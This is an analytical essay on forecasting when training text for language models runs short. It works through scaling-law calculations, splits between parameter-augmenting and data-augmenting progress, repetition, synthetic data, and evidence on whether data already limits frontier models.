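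Compute is a more immediate obstacle than the shape of the curves. Each member of the best ensemble in the 200-million-token experiments had seven parameters per token, while Chinchilla had one parameter for every 20 tokens. Keeping the ensemble's ratio at 10 trillion tokens would require networks of 70 trillion parameters. Training five of them for 16 passes each would take about 3 × 10²⁹ operations, more than 500,000 times Chinchilla's training compute. The benefit of hidden tokens also shrank when networks were small relative to their data. A laboratory with trillions of tokens and networks small enough to train should therefore expect a multiplier well below 5 from these techniques, though the multiplier would rise if compute kept growing and the supply of text did not.

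## Forecasting when training text runs short

A laboratory that keeps adding compute while its text stays the same will get much more out of some algorithmic gains than others. With the augmented Chinchilla law, forecasting the result takes five steps:

1. Set the supply of distinct tokens, and decide whether training may repeat them.
2. Project training compute, and divide it by 6D to get the number of parameters.
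3. Project the total algorithmic gain, ab, and choose a split between a and b.
4. Calculate the loss.
5. Repeat the calculation with other splits, since the evidence does not settle which one is right.

### How much text there is

The standard estimate, from *Will we run out of data?* by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), is that the effective stock of public human-written text is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They multiplied the number of pages in Google's index, roughly 250 billion, by the amount of text on an average page, which gave about 510 trillion tokens. They then assumed that 10 to 40 percent of web text is good enough to train on, and that repeating it in training can be as useful as having up to five times as much text.

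The effective stock of 300 trillion tokens already includes repetition. Removing it leaves roughly 50 to 200 trillion distinct tokens, and 100 trillion is a reasonable middle value. A forecaster who starts from 300 trillion and then allows several passes over the text counts repetition twice.

Other sources of data are larger but harder to use. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the whole web, including closed platforms and private messages, holds about 3,100 trillion tokens. Privacy law makes much of this text hard to use, and competing companies own different parts of it. Even if a laboratory could use it all, the extra text would delay a shortage by only about a year and a half. Paying people to write would not help much either. Ten million people typing all day for a year would produce about 70 trillion words and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

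Token counts also depend on the tokenizer. Motif 3, a Korean model from 2026, trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, but the same text would be more than 15 trillion tokens under any of the tokenizers that Motif 3's was compared with (*Motif 3*, 2026). An analyst who overlooked this would mistake the longer tokens for a gain in data efficiency of at least 20 percent.

### How earlier exhaustion dates have fared

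The same group's first forecast, made in 2022, was wrong. They predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024, according to their later summary, although PBS reported the date as 2026. They had estimated the stock of such text at about 10 trillion tokens, but Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion in April 2024.

The group's main mistake was underestimating the supply of high-quality text. They had assumed that about half of it was web pages and half was curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Later work showed that carefully filtered web pages could do better than curated text, which raised the estimate fivefold. Evidence that models can learn from several passes over the same text raised it by another factor of two to five.

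The revised forecast has a median date of 2028 and an 80 percent interval from 2026 to 2032, so it is too early to judge. It also includes a scenario in which developers train small networks on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends, to make them cheaper to run. In the most extreme case, developers would have used up the stock of text by 2025, which did not happen.

Published training sets have grown more slowly than the median forecast implied. Growth of 2.4 times a year from 10 trillion tokens in 2024 would give about 58 trillion in 2026. Epoch AI lists 30 trillion for Llama 4 and 36 trillion for Qwen3, both from April 2025. (Its figure of 150 trillion for gpt-oss-120b looks like an outlier, since it lists 23 trillion for a smaller model released at the same time.) In 2026, DeepSeek reported more than 32 trillion for DeepSeek-V4, and Recode China AI's *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up*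 gives 28.5 trillion for GLM-5, up from 23 trillion for its predecessor.

These are all open models, and the developers of the leading closed models rarely publish such figures. If the largest sets are now about 32 trillion tokens and resume growing by the historically estimated 2.4 to 3.7 times a year, they will reach 300 trillion in about two years. So 2028 is still plausible only if growth picks up again.

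### How fast compute is growing

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of five per year since 2020. Elsewhere, Epoch AI gives a 90 percent interval of four to six.

Compute growth could slow, because the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the scaling since 2018, and Epoch AI expects that compute growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. But Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, and the compute used by OpenAI and Anthropic has been growing faster than the total. Fourfold growth a year is a slightly cautious assumption for the next three years.

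### Three years on 15 trillion tokens

Training a network with 1 trillion parameters, all active for every token, on one pass through 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²⁵ operations. This is less than a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4, the largest run in Epoch AI's summary. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model with almost the same parameter and token counts, but it needed only about a thirtieth as many operations because only 32 billion of its parameters are active for any one token.

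With the coefficients from Besiroglu and colleagues, the two penalties at the start are

parameters: 482.01/(10¹²)^0.3478 = 0.0323

data: 2085.43/(1.5 × 10¹³)^0.3658 = 0.0316

The reducible loss is 0.0639, and the split of compute is close to the best one.

For three years, compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold a year. The threefold rate is close to what Ho and colleagues' halving time of 8 months implies. Compute therefore grows by a factor of 4³ = 64, and ab reaches 3³ = 27. The laboratory gets no new text and does not repeat what it has, so all of the extra compute goes into a network of 64 trillion parameters. The parameter penalty falls to

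0.0323/64^0.3478 = 0.0323/4.25 = 0.0076

Without algorithmic progress, the data penalty stays at 0.0316 and the reducible loss ends at 0.0392.

If all the progress is parameter-augmenting, a is 27. The parameter penalty falls further, to 0.0076/27^0.3478 = 0.0024, and the reducible loss is

0.0024 + 0.0316 = 0.0340

If all the progress is data-augmenting, b is 27. The data penalty falls to 0.0316/27^0.3658 = 0.0095, and the reducible loss is

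0.0076 + 0.0095 = 0.0171

With unlimited text, only the product abC matters. It grows by a factor of 27 × 64 = 1,728, and the reducible loss falls as its 0.178th power:

0.0639/1,728^0.1783 = 0.0639/3.78 = 0.0169

Here are the reducible losses year by year:

| Year | No progress | All a | All b | Unlimited text, any split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| 1 | 0.052 | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.041 |
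| 2 | 0.044 | 0.037 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| 3 | 0.039 | 0.034 | 0.017 | 0.017 |

After one year, the two kinds of progress differ by only 0.004. By the third year the difference is 0.017, about two thirds of the gap the same law predicts between Gopher and Chinchilla. The laboratory with only parameter-augmenting progress also ends up worse off than one with unlimited text and no algorithmic progress, which would reach 0.030.

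### The error in using a single efficiency rate

Many forecasts multiply physical compute by a single historical rate of algorithmic progress, with the unstated assumption that training text is unlimited. In this example, that method gives a 1,728-fold rise in effective compute and a reducible loss of 0.017.

The error is easier to see if each loss in the example is converted into the growth in compute that would produce it with unlimited text and no better algorithms. For purely parameter-augmenting progress, that growth is 34-fold, about a fiftieth of the growth in the single-rate forecast. A longer forecast period would not close the gap. If text stays at 15 trillion tokens and b stays at 1, no amount of compute or parameter efficiency is equivalent to more than about a 52-fold increase. Villalobos and colleagues made a similar calculation for 300 trillion tokens and found that larger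 networks alone could deliver the equivalent of up to about 100 times more compute before progress levelled off.

Developers' own figures can lead readers to make this mistake. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* reports that Kimi K3 has about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of the previous model because of changes in architecture, training methods and data. That single number is enough to forecast the next model only if its developer can get as much text as it wants.

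### What the vision and language estimates imply

Erdil and Besiroglu's estimates for image classifiers, converted to parameters and data, make about 38 percent of the logarithmic gain data-augmenting. For language models, the preprint by Ho and colleagues makes it 94 percent. Applying those shares to the same 27-fold gain gives:

| Split | a | b | Reducible loss | Equivalent growth in compute | Tokens wanted (trillions) |
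|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All parameters | 27 | 1 | 0.034 | 34 | 590 |
| Vision | 7.8 | 3.5 | 0.024 | 255 | 171 |
| Even | 5.2 | 5.2 | 0.022 | 440 | 114 |
| Language | 1.2 | 22 | 0.017 | 1,540 | 27 |
| All data | 1 | 27 | 0.017 | 1,640 | 22 |

The last column shows how much text the best network would use in the third year if the supply were unlimited. Under the language split, it would use only 27 trillion tokens, so having 15 trillion reduces the equivalent growth in compute very little. Under the vision split, it would use 171 trillion, and the shortage cuts that growth by a factor of nearly seven.

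The split therefore affects when text runs out as well as how much the shortage matters. With 100 trillion distinct tokens available, a laboratory scaling this way would reach the limit after about a year and a half if progress were all parameter-augmenting, a little over two years with the vision split, and about ten years with the language split. Villalobos and colleagues did not model this effect. Their projection from compute keeps the ratio at 20 tokens per parameter, and they say they do not know what fraction of past efficiency gains came from doing more with less data. They consider it possible that data efficiency is improving fast enough to make up for the exhausted stock, which would be true under the language split but not the vision split.

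Each study's interval for the yearly growth of effective data includes both no growth and threefold growth. That range covers every row of the table, so a forecaster can't use either study to choose among them.

### Repeating the text

The example assumes a single pass, which no laboratory short of text would choose. By the formula that Muennighoff and colleagues fitted, four passes are worth 3.7 times as much text. In the third year, the laboratory could make four passes with a network of 16 trillion parameters for the same compute. These are the resulting losses:

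| Passes | No progress | All a | All b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.039 | 0.034 | 0.017 |
| 4 | 0.032 | 0.023 | 0.018 |
| 16 | 0.033 | 0.020 | 0.024 |

Four passes over the training text without algorithmic progress do better than a single pass with a 27-fold parameter-augmenting gain. Repetition also makes the split between the two kinds of progress matter less. If each laboratory chooses the best number of passes in the table, the gap between the two pure cases shrinks from 0.017 to about 0.003. This is the most serious objection to the example for a forecast of only three years.

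Repeating text helps only temporarily, because no number of passes is worth more than about 16 times the original text. If progress is all parameter-augmenting, the amount of text needed to train the best network grows 3.4-fold a year, so a 16-fold increase lasts a little over two years. This calculation is optimistic for networks this large. It leaves out the formula's separate discount for networks too big for their text, and Qin and colleagues found that the value of a repeated token depends on the size of the network.

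### Exponents and the form of the law

The networks behind the Chinchilla law had at most about 16 billion parameters, so applying it to 64 trillion is a huge extrapolation. Hao and Merrill also cite fits to three recent families of language models that give different exponents, with α between 0.18 and 0.25 and β between 0.21 and 0.23. Starting from a balanced split of compute, these exponents make the reducible loss after three years 20 to 29 percent lower with purely data-augmenting progress than with purely parameter-augmenting progress, compared with 50 percent lower under the corrected Chinchilla exponents.

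The additive form may bias the example in the opposite direction. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, scarce text hurt large networks more than small ones. If that also holds at this scale, the example understates the harm to a network of 64 trillion parameters, and b would be worth more.

Progress could change an exponent instead of a multiplier. Raising β from 0.366 to 0.406 is equivalent to b = 27 for a training set of 15 trillion tokens, but it would be equivalent to only b = 8 in an experiment with 200 million tokens. A forecaster who applied the multiplier from the small experiment to the larger training set would underestimate the gain by a factor of more than three.

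### Synthetic data and reinforcement learning

Synthetic text could expand the supply of training text far beyond what people have written. OpenAI's models alone were reportedly generating about 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. Villalobos and colleagues considered such text one of the most promising ways around a shortage, especially in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. The evidence for ordinary prose was mixed, because models that train repeatedly on their own output can lose the variety of human writing. In the forecast, useful synthetic text counts as either extra D or a higher b, not both.

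The forecast mostly excludes reinforcement learning, because the Chinchilla law predicts only the loss on text. Reinforcement learning also takes compute away from pretraining. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on scaling up the later stages of training with a smaller model.

A shortage of text makes it more attractive to move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning. If progress is all parameter-augmenting, moving half of the third year's pretraining compute to reinforcement learning would raise the loss by less than 0.001. Total compute may then grow fourfold while pretraining compute grows much more slowly, and the loss on text becomes a poorer guide to what the models can do.

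### Scarcity and the direction of research

Both historical splits come from a time when text was plentiful and laboratories had no particular reason to prefer one kind of gain. Economists who study directed technical change ask how such incentives steer research. Acemoglu argues that scarcity makes an input expensive, which raises the value of methods that save it, but that methods that improve an abundant input have a larger market. When the elasticity of substitution between the inputs is below 1, the first effect is stronger and research turns towards the scarce input.

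The elasticity in the corrected Chinchilla law is about 0.74, so the argument predicts a turn towards data efficiency. A one percent rise in a lowers the loss by about α percent of the parameter penalty, and a one percent rise in b lowers it by about β percent of the data penalty. In the worked example, these reductions are almost equal at the start. After three years of growing compute and no algorithmic progress, the reduction from raising b is 4.4 times as large, which creates a strong incentive to improve data efficiency. The ratio would not have changed under a Cobb-Douglas law.

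Villalobos and colleagues made a less formal version of this prediction. They noted that laboratories spent far more on compute than on obtaining data. They expected a shortage to reverse this and thought the resulting research would probably succeed. Recent work fits the first part of the prediction. *Pre-training under infinite compute*, the public Slowrun contest and the studies by Xu, Qin and their colleagues all appeared within about a year, and all are attempts to get more out of limited text.

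Acemoglu's theory concerns the direction of research effort, but an incentive to work on data efficiency does not guarantee progress, since data efficiency may be harder to improve than parameter efficiency. A forecaster can reasonably raise the data-augmenting share above the vision estimate for later years, but assuming that b will grow as fast as the laboratory needs would be circular.

In Hao and Merrill's model, a laboratory with a fixed supply of text gains nothing from a network larger than that text can support, so its most profitable spending on training falls as chips get cheaper, and the example's 64-fold growth in compute would not happen. That conclusion is too strong because it relies on their assumption that parameters and tokens cannot replace each other, but it is still doubtful that a laboratory with fixed text would increase its compute as much as the example assumes.

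### Is text already a binding limit?

The best evidence for a limit on training text is that published training sets have stayed at around 30 trillion tokens since the spring of 2025, after more than doubling in the year before. Xu and colleagues, writing in June 2026, expect compute to keep growing faster than the supply of text and think pretraining is likely to become data-constrained. New web pages may not help much, because some of them are not new human writing. Pew Research Center cites a 2026 study that found AI authorship in 35 percent of newly published web material.

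Some kinds of text are already scarce, which a single total for D does not show. Stan reported in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (August 2026) that Chinese makes up only 1.3 percent of web content and that Beijing plans to build national datasets by 2028. If that share applies to tokens, the indexed web holds about 7 trillion tokens of Chinese before filtering and perhaps 1 or 2 trillion after. Developers can partly make up for this with good text in other languages, according to evidence cited in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), which studies pretraining when one kind of text is scarce and general text is plentiful.

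However, 30 trillion tokens is only about a third of the middle estimate for distinct usable text. The plateau could instead reflect developers choosing better text over more text, or shifting effort to later stages of training. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 was pretrained on more data than any earlier model, yet was not judged markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, possibly because other laboratories had better algorithms.

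Progress in capabilities has not slowed either. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without reasoning training gained 6 points a year. Companies are also spending as if they do not expect a shortage of text to stop them soon, although they may be wrong. Epoch AI estimates that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, and Hao and Merrill find that current spending could be profitable for a laboratory limited by compute but not for one limited by data.

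The amount of general text is therefore probably not yet the main limit on leading models, though a lack of high-quality text in particular languages and subjects may be. General text will quite likely run short later this decade if pretraining keeps scaling and data efficiency improves only as fast as the vision estimate suggests. A shortage would make further progress on text prediction harder well before it stopped progress in abilities that models learn from checkable tasks.
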